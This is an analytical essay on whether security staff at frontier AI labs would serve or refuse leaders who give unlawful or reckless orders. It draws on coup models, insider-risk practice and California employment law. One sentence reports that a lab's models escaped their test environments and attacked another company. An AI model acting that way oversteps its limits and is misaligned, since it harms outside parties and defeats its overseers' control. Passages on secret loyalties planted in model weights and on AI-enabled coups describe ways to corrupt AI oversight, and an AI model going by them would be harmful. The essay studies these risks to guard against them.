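# Would security staff at frontier AI labs serve their leaders or refuse them?

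## What security staff at an AI lab control, and why their loyalty matters

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its security staff are the employees and guards who control access to its systems and buildings or investigate breaches of that access. They mostly guard against thieves, spies and hackers. But they can also grant or refuse a chief executive access to a server, so it matters whose orders they would follow if the company's leaders asked for something unlawful or reckless. There is little direct evidence on this question. Most of the relevant evidence comes from armies, police forces, government agencies and ordinary companies, and it only partly applies to AI labs.

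### Model weights and who can reach them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which training adjusts repeatedly against huge quantities of data until the model does its tasks well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server" and that somebody can steal it. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums of money and scarce expertise, but copying the weights takes neither. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model where the company that built it cannot monitor its use.

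Theft is the most obvious worry, but there are others. Labs also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, which lack the safety restrictions of the public ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (July 2026) lists what people with privileged access to these versions might do among the biggest worries about models that labs use internally. Someone who can alter a model's weights, rather than just read them, could also give it what *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a "secret loyalty", so that it works covertly for one person or group while appearing to serve everybody. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models are not capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties, but that models may be in the near future.

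Few people need direct access to a model's weights. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Other outsiders use the model through an interface, which doesn't give them the weights. The research institute RAND (2024) urged labs to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and authorize fewer people to access them, but found neither measure in wide use. A FAR.AI talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025), described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of the highest of RAND's five security levels within three years. Each such step makes theft harder for outsiders, but also leaves more control over the weights with the few people who still have access.

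Security staff may come close to holding a veto over a model's weights, but they have very little control over the methods behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a brief chat or a glance at a screen can give some of them away.

### Four security jobs

Security work falls roughly into four parts. Companies divide it differently, and a small lab may give two of these parts to one team.

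| Job | What it opens and closes | What it sees | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Accounts, permissions, network connections | Records of who used which system, and when | A login, a transfer of weights, a change that needs its approval |
| Physical security | Doors, server rooms, data center gates | Entry records, cameras, visitors | A person or a piece of equipment going in or out |
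| Insider risk | Investigations of colleagues | Staff activity across systems, sometimes personnel information | A suspect's access, usually by asking information security to suspend it |
| Executive protection | Physical access to senior executives | Their travel, meetings and visitors | A visitor, or a journey |

Information security staff matter most for protecting the weights, because their senior engineers have privileged access, which lets them change systems, accounts, logs or other people's permissions. An engineer with that access can expose what a colleague did, and may also be able to hide it. One safeguard is multi-party authorization, which requires several people to approve an action. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it before a lab deploys a new model or changes its training data, along with logs that nobody can secretly rewrite.

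Door guards matter less when staff can reach a model over a network, and more when a system is offline and someone has to go to it in person. In July 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described fingerprint scans at OpenAI's offices, extra security personnel for sites such as data centers, and proprietary technology that the company had moved to offline systems.

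An insider risk team watches for theft, leaks or sabotage by people who already have access. This work is part of personnel security, which *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes as the measures an organisation takes against the risks from trusted human insiders. The forum post *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends looking out for money trouble, dissatisfaction, sudden wealth and odd office hours, and pooling the results with cybersecurity and personnel departments. These are proposals and don't show what any lab does. Labs do have reason to worry about insiders. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives'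 visits to Saudi Arabia, the kind of information an executive protection team guards.

Bodyguards matter in a struggle for control of the company, because they know where its leaders are and decide who gets near them. Of the security staff, they have the least to do with the model weights.

### Who gives the orders

On paper, security staff answer to the chief information security officer, the executive who protects the company's systems and data, who answers to the chief executive or somebody close to them. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The owners normally choose the board, although some labs give a nonprofit or a trust a part in that choice. Regulators can bind the company where a statute gives them the power, and a court order overrides an instruction from anybody inside. In practice, a security engineer rarely deals with most of this chain and takes orders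 from a manager or whichever executive takes an interest. At OpenAI, the president and the chief information security officer make many of the daily decisions, according to employees who spoke to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) for *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

Two situations strain the chain of command. In one, everybody agrees who is in charge, but the order is bad. It may be unlawful, meaning that carrying it out would break a law, a court order or a binding regulatory order, such as by deleting records that a judge has told the company to keep. Or it may be reckless, risking grave harm without breaking any clear rule. Reckless orders are harder to handle, because the employee has only their own judgment to set against the boss's, and they are probably also more common. Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees warned top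 executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked another company.

In the other situation, the order is ordinary, but people dispute who may give it. Imagine that a board votes to dismiss a chief executive, who calls the vote invalid. A director phones the engineer on duty and asks them to close the chief executive's accounts. The chief executive also phones and asks the engineer to lock out the directors. The engineer can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because whoever already has access would keep it.

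Research on military coups suggests how such a moment might go. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, summarised one account of it in the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In that account, soldiers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting at each other, so the plotters' main task is to convince everybody that the matter is already settled, which is why they seize radio stations. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest wait to see what happens. Engineers at a company don't risk execution, and a court may settle the quarrel within days, so they should feel less pressure to guess the winner. However, even if a court restores a chief executive to office, it can't recall files that were copied during the quarrel.

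### The forms a refusal can take

Outright defiance is only one way of not carrying out an order, and perhaps not the usual one. Security staff can:

- delay, by asking for the order in writing, for a ticket number, or for the legal department's opinion;
- offer a safer substitute, such as supervised access for an hour in place of a permanent permission;
- escalate, which means taking the order to a more senior manager, the company's lawyers or the board;
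- decline, openly, and stay in the job;
- report the order to a regulator, the police, a legislator or a journalist;
- resign.

Delay, escalation and resignation affect an order differently. Delay stops it only temporarily, but it doesn't require the employee to be brave or to decide who is right, and an order that depends on haste or secrecy may fail if it has to wait a day. Escalation works if the person above is willing to act. NDTV's sources say that OpenAI employees raised security worries with top leaders and the board over several years, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. (OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program working.) Resignation can alarm outsiders, but it also lets leadership fill the post with someone more obliging.

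A single refusal may or may not block anything, and that depends on how the company has set up its approvals. Suppose a sensitive change needs two approvals, ten employees are able to give one, and each of the ten would refuse an improper request with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. If the system picks the two approvers at random, the request fails 96% of the time, since $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. If the executive may go from desk to desk until two people agree, the request fails only when at least nine of the ten refuse:

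$$0.8^{10} + 10 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8^{9} \approx 0.38$$

The same staff, just as principled, now let it through 62% of the time. Real employees don't decide independently. One open refusal may encourage others to refuse, the first approval may reassure them, and somebody might notice an executive asking one person after another for a signature. Still, if leaders can choose whom they ask, the average loyalty of a security department can be less informative than the loyalty of its most pliable members.

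### Why fewer people may be able to say no

All this would be a modest problem of corporate governance if leaders still needed the rest of their staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the longest argument that they may soon stop needing them. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and those people can stall, refuse or talk to the press. This check is far from perfect, as the report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But each time, the plotters had to win people over, or at least keep them passive, both during the coup and afterwards. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back when discontent had spread through the society it depended on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same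 point about dictators, and adds that their dependence on people would end if AI that obeyed them could perform the key functions of the state.

Forethought applies this to the labs as well. Today many researchers need the strongest models for their daily work, so many people could notice if a leader misused one. Once AI systems can do the research, the company needs fewer researchers, and leadership can restrict access further on grounds of security or productivity. The strongest models might then be open to only a handful of executives, and the company would no longer need the labour that a researcher could withhold.

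Anthropic says its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, Transformer reports, but code is only part of research. Human researchers are sought after and still have a good deal of bargaining power for now. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that they must act to use this power, and proposes that they organise and press for a say in how their companies evaluate models, perhaps with a representative on the board.

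Security staff matter because somebody must still administer the accounts, guard the data center and read the logs. This step extends Forethought's argument and is weaker than the ones before it, because security work could be automated too. Security staff may remain the last people who control access for only a few years. If AI systems come to grant permissions and review logs, no human will be there to refuse an improper order, and the outcome will depend on how those systems respond to it.

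Executives may also find ways around security staff. Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers on a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely ones, and they single out senior executives for particular scrutiny. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them. The paper cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for executives deceiving on a large scale when nobody holds them to account, though none of the three had anything like model weights to guard. Forethought similarly calls for security that is "robust to even the most senior insiders". That would put an insider risk team in an awkward position, because it would have to monitor the executives who decide its budget.

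In a 2025 scenario by Kastner, which the AI Futures Project published, a few compliant security employees give a chief executive access on a pretext, and the company's AI models end up secretly loyal to him. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of how real employees behave. It assumes a power-hungry executive, a single company far ahead of its rivals, and AI whose goals developers can set but outsiders can't check. The authors say the assumption that developers can set those goals might well be false. Their guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%. They also think a government that took the danger seriously should be able to prevent it.

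### The case against guards who overrule

The same position could equally let security staff stop a disaster. If most researchers have gone, an engineer who insists on a second approval may be the only person left whom an executive has to persuade. Forethought says that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and nothing in a security engineer's job rules out that reluctance. Security staff may even be better than most people at refusing such orders, because their job is to distrust unusual requests.

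But more defiance would not always be better. A chief executive answers to a board, and the board to owners and courts, however imperfectly, but an engineer who locks out the chief executive on grounds of conscience answers in that moment to nobody. The engineer may also be wrong, because labs deliberately keep staff ignorant of each other's work. OpenAI uses a system called "information tenting", in which only people formally "read in" to a project may discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. An order that looks sinister to staff on one project may have a good reason known only to staff on another. Security staff might also block an order that is the safer course, such as shutting down a dangerous model or admitting an inspector. From outside, an employee who blocks access out of principle can look much like the ideologically motivated insider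 on Banerjee and Aarne's list of threats.

Forethought faces a version of this problem when it asks how AI systems should treat unclear orders. It concedes that institutional leaders have legitimate authority and that laws, instructions and morality often conflict. Developers could train the systems to defer to a committee that interprets the rules, but then the committee could seize power. A security department in the committee's role would pose the same problem.

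It matters a good deal whether staff withhold their help or use their access to take control. An engineer who won't approve a request and tells the board why leaves the decision with people entitled to make it, while one who changes the passwords takes the decision away from them. Forethought's proposals for the labs include strong independent boards, several approvers for sensitive access, and protected channels for whistleblowers, and they mostly support withholding help. But the permissions that let staff withhold help generally also let them take control. Rulers have long had this problem with their armies. Political scientists call it the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove or defy that ruler.

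## Models of guards and rulers, and the data that test them

Five centuries ago, Machiavelli warned princes that a capable mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness at their expense, and an incapable one will lose the war. Scholars have mostly assumed since then that this problem, known as the guardianship dilemma, gets worse as a ruler's enemies get stronger, because she then needs a bigger army, which can overthrow her more easily. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) puts this reasoning into a mathematical model and shows that it overlooks the fact that an officer who seizes power then has to face the same enemies.

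### A general who inherits the enemy

The model has two players, a ruler and a general. First, the ruler picks a general from one of the country's social groups, decides how competent he should be, and gives him military resources, which cost her something. The general then either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Finally, a foreign or domestic enemy from outside the government attacks whoever is in charge.

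The general's payoff is 1 if he ends up ruling and 0 if he loses to the ruler or to the enemy. If he stays loyal and beats the enemy he gets $b$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his social group does under the existing order. A coup attempt costs him $c$, whether or not it works. Let $S$ be his fighting strength (his competence multiplied by his resources) and $T$ the enemy's strength, on a scale where the ruler's own guard has strength 1. The general beats the ruler's guard with probability $S/(S+1)$ and the enemy with probability $S/(S+T)$. He stays loyal if

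$$b \cdot \frac{S}{S+T} \;\ge\; \frac{S}{S+1}\cdot\frac{S}{S+T} - c$$

On the left he has to win one fight, against the enemy. On the right he has to win two and pay for the coup as well. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{S}{c}\left(\frac{S}{S+1} - b - c\right)$$

A strong enough enemy keeps the guard loyal, because he would gain little by seizing a throne he would probably soon lose. McMahon and Slantchev call this a "circling the wagons" effect.

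Their graphs use $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0.30$. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces an enemy of strength 4 gets 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from loyalty and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. If the enemy's strength is 1, he gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels.

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can make the same calculation and arm her general accordingly. Given the paper's other numbers, a ruler facing an enemy of strength 1 would want a general of strength 3, but that general would rebel. She therefore limits his strength to about 2.2, which keeps him loyal but lowers the chance of beating the enemy from 75% to 69%. McMahon and Slantchev prove that no coup ever happens in this version of the model, because the ruler can always keep the general loyal, if necessary by weakening the army.

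To explain why real armies rebel, the model adds that generals, who study the enemy for a living, often know more about it than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a weak enemy gives her general little strength. He stays loyal whatever happens, but he can't cope if the enemy turns out to be strong. A ruler who expects a strong enemy gives him more, and if she is wrong, she has armed a general who has nothing to fear from outside. In the example, a ruler who is wrongly sure she faces an enemy of strength 4 gives her general a strength of 4, and he then rebels and wins with probability 0.8. On this account, coups come from disagreement about the size of the threat much more than from the size itself.

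The proofs depend on the strong assumptions that every general would take power if he could do it safely, that resources help him equally against the enemy and against the ruler, and that the ruler never runs out of money. More importantly for the question of refusal, the general in the model is a single person whose whole army follows him. McMahon and Slantchev say they are not modelling how plotters organise a coup.

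### Guards who stand aside

Their general can fight for the ruler or against her. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) adds a third option, in which the army stands aside and lets a popular uprising or a rebellion win. Paine argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so dictators fear it mainly because it might stand aside, and less because it might stage a coup.

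Suppose the general in the example could also stand aside and keep a lesser post under the new government, which he values at 0.2 (an invented figure). Against the enemy of strength 4, he now stands aside, because loyalty is worth only 0.125 to him and a coup 0.10. A stronger enemy would make fighting less attractive but standing aside no worse. With this option, strong enemies produce disloyalty, the opposite of what McMahon and Slantchev found.

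The exception is an enemy who would get rid of the officers along with the ruler. The general then gains nothing by standing aside, and the original model applies again. Paine likewise finds that a competent army stays loyal only against radical movements that threaten the regime's whole elite.

The two models differ mainly in what the guards expect to happen to them after the ruler falls. For a company's security staff, Paine's assumption seems much closer to the truth. If a board dismisses the chief executive, the next one will still need people to run the accounts and guard the data center, so good security engineers can expect to keep their jobs. They have little reason to take risks for the old chief executive. But they might well side with leadership against a regulator who wanted to shut the company down.

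Some regimes seem to escape the dilemma because of how they began. Meng and Paine note in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. They argue that this is because a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control to win battles, and after years of this both sides believe each other's promises to share power. A lab's founders and early employees may trust each other for similar reasons, but recent hires have no such history with the leadership. Even for the early employees, working together at a lab is a weaker test of trust than fighting a civil war.

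### Loyal or competent subordinates

A ruler can also protect herself by choosing whom to appoint. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why a dictator might deliberately choose a mediocre subordinate. Gehlbach, a political scientist who studies autocracy, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

The vizier in the title is an adviser who knows things about the ruler's enemies that the ruler doesn't. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong those enemies are, and therefore when betrayal would benefit him. A less competent vizier betrays the ruler less often, and the ruler can keep him loyal with less money. But the ruler does not hire a completely incompetent vizier, who would waste resources because he can't tell a weak enemy from a strong one.

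McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy, and that a ruler saves little by hiring a cheap vizier if he loses the war. In their own model, the ruler always hires the most competent general available and controls him through his budget. Competence costs her nothing, but resources are costly, so it makes no sense to give a lot of them to someone who will squander them. They treat loyalty as something a general does when his pay, his chances and his enemies make it worthwhile, rather than as a trait.

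McMahon and Slantchev test the idea on Saddam Hussein's generals. Before the war with Iran, Saddam filled senior posts with loyal members of his party. Many of them did badly, and he replaced them with better officers. If dictators trade competence for loyalty, he should have removed these capable and now dangerous men once the war ended in 1988. They followed the 27 other members of the high command of 1987 and 1988 for about the next two years. Eleven kept the same post and eight were promoted. Two retired, one died in combat, one died in an accident, and the other four disappear from the record. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of the generals who were still alive.

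This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only one dictator and 27 men. Saddam also invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he may never have thought he could do without good generals. He kept choosing them from the groups closest to him, which means he wanted both loyalty and competence and, in the end, could mostly get them. Sonin's side also makes modest claims. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the vizier paper's two authors calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea and is often no use for precise estimates.

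Company leaders can use both methods of control. They can hire excellent engineers and give each of them narrow permissions, which is McMahon and Slantchev's solution and also ordinary good security practice. Or they can appoint a pliable chief information security officer. A few compliant people in the posts that approve access would be enough for a leader planning something improper, whereas filling the whole department with mediocrities would leave the company open to foreign hackers. A weak engineer is also less likely than an expert to notice what an order would do, and so might carry out an unlawful one without realising it.

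Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be to a dictator. That choice determines the dictator's chance of survival, and it depends on how well the subordinate could do elsewhere. A talented person with other offers has less to lose if the leader loses power, and top security engineers usually have other offers.

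### People who refuse only if others do

An order to a real security force passes through many people, and each has reason to watch the others. Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, model a leader who orders agents to repress a protest movement. When the movement is weak, one agent's decision doesn't depend much on what the others do. When the movement is strong, repression works only if enough agents take part, so agents who expect their colleagues to disobey also disobey. A leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and add it to the two usual restraints on abuse, punishment and moral norms.

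A very simple version fits in one line. Suppose that a guard who helps with a plan suffers a penalty $L$ if the plan fails and nothing if it succeeds, and that refusing costs $C$ (a lost job, for example). The guard believes that the plan will succeed with probability $q$. He complies when

$$(1-q)\times L < C$$

With $L = 10$ and $C = 2$, he complies when $q$ is above 0.8. At $q = 0.9$ the expected penalty for helping is 1, which is less than $C$, so helping looks safer than refusing. At $q = 0.7$ it is 3, which is more than $C$, so he refuses. The calculation leaves out his opinion of the order, which is the same in both cases.

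News about colleagues works through $q$. Say the guard thinks the plan has a 95% chance if his colleague cooperates and a 45% chance if she doesn't. At first he puts the chance that she will refuse at 10%, so

$$q = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$$

and he complies. Then he hears that she has been asking the legal department questions, and he raises his estimate to 40%. Now

$$q = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.75$$

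and he refuses. The tipping point is a 30% chance that she refuses, so he can switch sides while still thinking that she will probably go along.

Other staff then learn from his refusal. Suppose three engineers all have $L = 10$, and refusing costs them 1, 2 and 3. They stop complying when $q$ falls below 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. Suppose also that $q$ starts at 0.95 for everybody and that each open refusal lowers it by 0.1 for everybody. If a rumour lowers $q$ to 0.91, all three still comply. If a slightly worse rumour lowers it to 0.88, the first engineer refuses, which lowers $q$ to 0.78. The second then refuses, which lowers it to 0.68, and so the third refuses too. An outsider who saw only the results might think that the engineers in the second case had much stronger principles, although they are the same in both.

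This helps to explain how the same people can behave so differently within days. In January 2025, South Korea's presidential guards blocked the arrest of their president, then largely stood aside less than two weeks later. It also shows why a leader with an improper order would want to ask people privately, one at a time. If staff on one project are not allowed to talk to staff on another, as under OpenAI's "information tenting", an engineer who would have joined a refusal may never learn that one has begun.

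The formula's serious omission is conscience. A guard who thinks an order is wrong is worse off for complying even if the plan succeeds, and if that loss exceeds $C$, he refuses whatever his colleagues do. Such guards have a disproportionate effect because they can start the cascade. In laboratory experiments, subjects defy the experimenter more readily after seeing others do so. But a leader who knows which guards would refuse on conscience can avoid asking them.

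### How many people a leader needs

Suppose that five people hold access to something sensitive, and that each would comply with an improper order with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A leader who needs only one of them fails if all five refuse, which happens with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. So the leader succeeds 92% of the time, even though every one of the five is more likely to refuse than to comply. A leader who needs three succeeds with probability

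$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32$$

and one who needs all five succeeds with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. Changing the approval rule does more here than any plausible amount of ethics training.

These figures assume that the five decide independently, which is false if they are hand-picked or under shared pressure. If a leader chooses all five for their loyalty, each might comply with probability 0.8, and their decisions are linked because the same person selected them for the same reason. Shared pressure also links their decisions, because they have the same boss, read the same messages and worry about the same round of dismissals. Suppose that pressure is high on half of all occasions, when each complies with probability 0.7, and low on the other half, when each complies with probability 0.1, so that the average is still 0.4.

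| The five people | Leader needs one | Leader needs three | Leader needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.4 each | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| Shared pressure, 0.4 on average | 70% | 42% | 8% |
| Hand-picked, 0.8 each | over 99% | 94% | 33% |

Shared pressure makes people more likely to comply together or refuse together, which helps a leader who needs everybody and hurts one who needs a single volunteer. In the extreme case, where all five always do the same thing, the leader succeeds 40% of the time under any rule, so requiring more approvals gives no extra protection. Hand-picking is worse because it helps the leader in every column.

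Multi-party authorization is therefore much less useful if all the approvers report to the executive who wants the change. Three approvers, one each from security, the legal department and an outside auditor, would probably stop more bad orders than five from one team, but they would also stop or delay more good ones.

### Statistics on coups and defections

Coups account for more than two-thirds of the cases in which a dictator lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by Milan Svolik that McMahon and Slantchev cite. The 260 coups between 1919 and 2004 make up nearly 9% of all changes of leader in that period, including those in democracies. So it isn't unusual for guards to turn on the person they guard, at least where the law offers no other way to remove him.

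The data fit the "circling the wagons" idea fairly well. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies, by Piplani and Talmadge and by Arbatli and Arbatli, which find that coups are less likely while a country is at war or in an international crisis. This could be because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot and are less sure who would join them, or because a crisis rallies people around the leader. McMahon and Slantchev offer another explanation, that a war shows everyone how strong the enemy is and so removes the disagreement that causes coups. Nobody has measured that disagreement, but if this explanation is right, coups should become more likely the longer a country has been at peace.

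The evidence on military funding is harder to interpret. Jonathan Powell (2012) finds that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, and that their coups don't succeed more often. McMahon and Slantchev reply that he uses total military spending, which combines salaries with equipment. Higher salaries should make soldiers more content, while more equipment should make a coup easier. An AI lab can separate these effects more cleanly, because it can raise an engineer's pay without giving the engineer more permissions.

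Many rulers set up a rival force to watch the army, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries, finds that coup attempts fail more often where such forces exist outside the army's chain of command. These forces don't seem to deter attempts, and creating a new one can provoke a coup from officers who resent it. Powell, however, finds that such measures also reduce the number of attempts. Some governments also arm civilians. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2016), in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias*, argue that governments in countries such as Thailand, India and Libya have formed irregular armed groups partly to offset the risk of a coup by their regular forces.

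A company could copy this by having two teams check each other. For instance, an insider risk team could report to the board and see what the information security team does. That might well catch an engineer or executive who misuses access, but it might also cause the resentment that De Bruin describes. In work that McMahon and Slantchev discuss, Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who excluded rivals from the security forces made a coup less likely but a civil war more likely. A lab might face a similar side effect, because employees it pushes out can talk to journalists and regulators.

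Security staff are closer to the position of soldiers who might refuse to defend a ruler than to that of soldiers who might stage a coup. Most of the evidence on such refusals comes from mass protests. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think defection explains part of the difference, because soldiers are less willing to shoot at peaceful crowds and have less to fear if the protesters win. Neu (2021) also describes military defections as often crucial to the success of nonviolent campaigns. She distinguishes them from coups during a protest, which typically end in military rule and repression.

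It is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect, because soldiers abandon rulers who are about to fall anyway. The guard in the formula above refuses when he thinks the plan is too likely to fail, so refusals and failures would go together even if refusing had no effect. Suppose some plans fail 10% of the time and others 50%, for reasons unrelated to the guards, and the guards can tell which is which. With $L = 10$ and $C = 2$, they comply with all the safer plans and refuse all the riskier ones, and a researcher would find that plans fail five times as often when guards refuse. For rival forces the bias runs the other way. Rulers create them when they already fear a coup, so a simple comparison could make them look useless even if they help.

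The data also omit orders that were never given. If Dragu and Lupu are right, leaders hold back when they expect disobedience, so the most effective refusals are never recorded. A lab with no recorded refusals might have obedient staff, careful leaders, or leaders who don't ask because they expect staff to refuse.

Most coup statistics cover attempts to remove a leader, but the main worry at a lab is that a leader already in office will take more power than the rules allow. Political scientists call this a self-coup when it happens in a state. A self-coup is probably easier for guards to go along with than an ordinary coup, because they only have to keep obeying the person they already obey, and no one has to persuade them to stop. The failure rate of ordinary coups may therefore overstate how often a lab leader's attempt would fail.

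### From armies to a company

The biggest difference is that security staff at a lab have no weapons to rule with. A general who captures the palace can govern by force, but an engineer who locks the chief executive out of every system just controls some accounts until the company gets a court order or the police arrive, and can't make customers pay or colleagues work. The prize for a coup in McMahon and Slantchev's inequality therefore shrinks to almost nothing, so their main worry largely disappears. Paine's worry remains, because staff need no weapons to stand aside. The model weights are a partial exception, because an insider who steals a copy has something very valuable, though not control of the company.

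McMahon and Slantchev's argument about information applies better to AI labs. Security staff know more about attacks on the company than its leaders do, and the two can disagree sharply about the danger. In the model, a ruler who underestimates the enemy ends up with guards who are loyal but too weak. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues made roughly this complaint. McMahon and Slantchev also suggest that rulers may want to keep a rivalry going, because the enemy keeps the army loyal. Talk of foreign spies could do the same for a lab's leaders, even if the spies are real.

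Leaving is also much easier. A soldier who deserts may go to prison, while an engineer can resign and start elsewhere after a few weeks. This lowers the cost of refusing, $C$, and so makes refusal more likely. But the people who leave are the ones who would have refused. In the earlier example, five people each comply with probability 0.4, and a leader who needs three approvals succeeds 32% of the time. If two of them resign and leadership replaces them with people who comply with probability 0.8, the leader succeeds 62% of the time.

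Equity pay, meaning shares or a promise of shares, ties staff to the existing order as $b$ ties the general. In the earlier example, raising $b$ from 0.25 to 0.5 keeps the general of strength 4 loyal against any enemy. But shares tie an employee to the company, not to its chief executive. If the board and the chief executive fall out, staff with a lot of equity have reason to back whichever side will protect its value.

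Equity also changes the guard's calculation in two ways. If refusing means losing shares the guard hasn't yet received, $C$ might rise from 2 to 5, and the guard then complies whenever $q$ is above 0.5. If a failed plan would cause a scandal that makes the shares worthless, $L$ rises too, and at $L = 25$ the cutoff is back at 0.8. So equity should make staff more willing to follow a dubious order that nobody is likely to discover, and less willing to follow one that could ruin the company.

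Courts probably matter most. The guard's formula assumes that nobody punishes him if the plan succeeds, which is reasonable for a coup, because the winners then run the courts. A chief executive who wins a fight inside a company doesn't run the courts, and a prosecutor can still come for the people who helped. Let $P$ be the expected penalty after a success, so that the guard complies only when

$$(1-q)L + qP < C$$

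With $L = 10$ and $C = 2$, even a $P$ of 2 means that he never complies, however sure he is that the plan will work, so his expectations about colleagues stop mattering. This protection holds only while leadership can't capture the courts too, which is one reason Forethought worries about companies whose AI could rival a state. It also covers only unlawful orders. If an order is reckless but legal, $P$ is zero and $L$ may be little more than embarrassment. Once $L$ is no greater than $C$, the guard complies with any plan that has some chance of success.

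## What the law lets a security employee refuse

How much an engineer loses by refusing an order depends largely on whether the company may fire them for it. Companies usually may in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because employment there is normally "at will", which means that either side can end an open-ended contract at any time and for almost any reason. Section 2856 of the state's Labor Code, as given in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2856* (2025), also requires employees to follow their employer's directions unless that is impossible, unlawful, or a new and unreasonable burden on them. The section lists no exception for lawful orders that endanger other people.

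### Refusing to break the law

The main exception to at-will employment comes from *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co*. Tobriner (1980) held for the Supreme Court of California that an employer has no right to demand that an employee commit a crime, and that an employee fired for refusing can sue in tort, which allows punitive damages. Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield for 15 years when it fired him in March 1975, recording incompetence as the reason. Tameny alleged that the real reason was his refusal to pressure independent petrol stations to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. The ruling came five years after he was fired and only gave him the right to argue his case.

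The judgment built on a 1959 case about a union that had allegedly fired an employee for refusing to lie under oath. Both cases involved plain crimes. Justice Chin called the exception "narrow" in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co*, a later judgment of the same court.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, goes further because it also covers breaches of regulations. An employer may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in a breach, or for reporting one to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. An employee who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a breach, but an employee who refuses is protected only if taking part would actually be a breach.

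Patrick Nejadian, a health official in Los Angeles County, lost his case over this difference. After a wildfire in his district, he refused to approve some septic systems for owners who were rebuilding, because he thought the systems violated the plumbing code. His performance ratings fell, and years later a jury awarded him almost $300,000. The California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), because he had never shown that any of the approvals would break a specific rule. The code allowed exceptions after a fire. His lawyer also relied on the department's rebuilding guidelines, but the judges held that guidelines are not law.

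A security engineer who gets a strange request late at night is in a worse position than Nejadian, who knew the plumbing code well. To be sure of protection for refusing, the engineer would have to name the statute that the order breaks, and a court might decide years later that the order didn't break it. Raising the concern with a manager is legally much safer than refusing, because telling a manager "I think this is illegal" counts as a report, and a report requires only a reasonable belief that the order is illegal.

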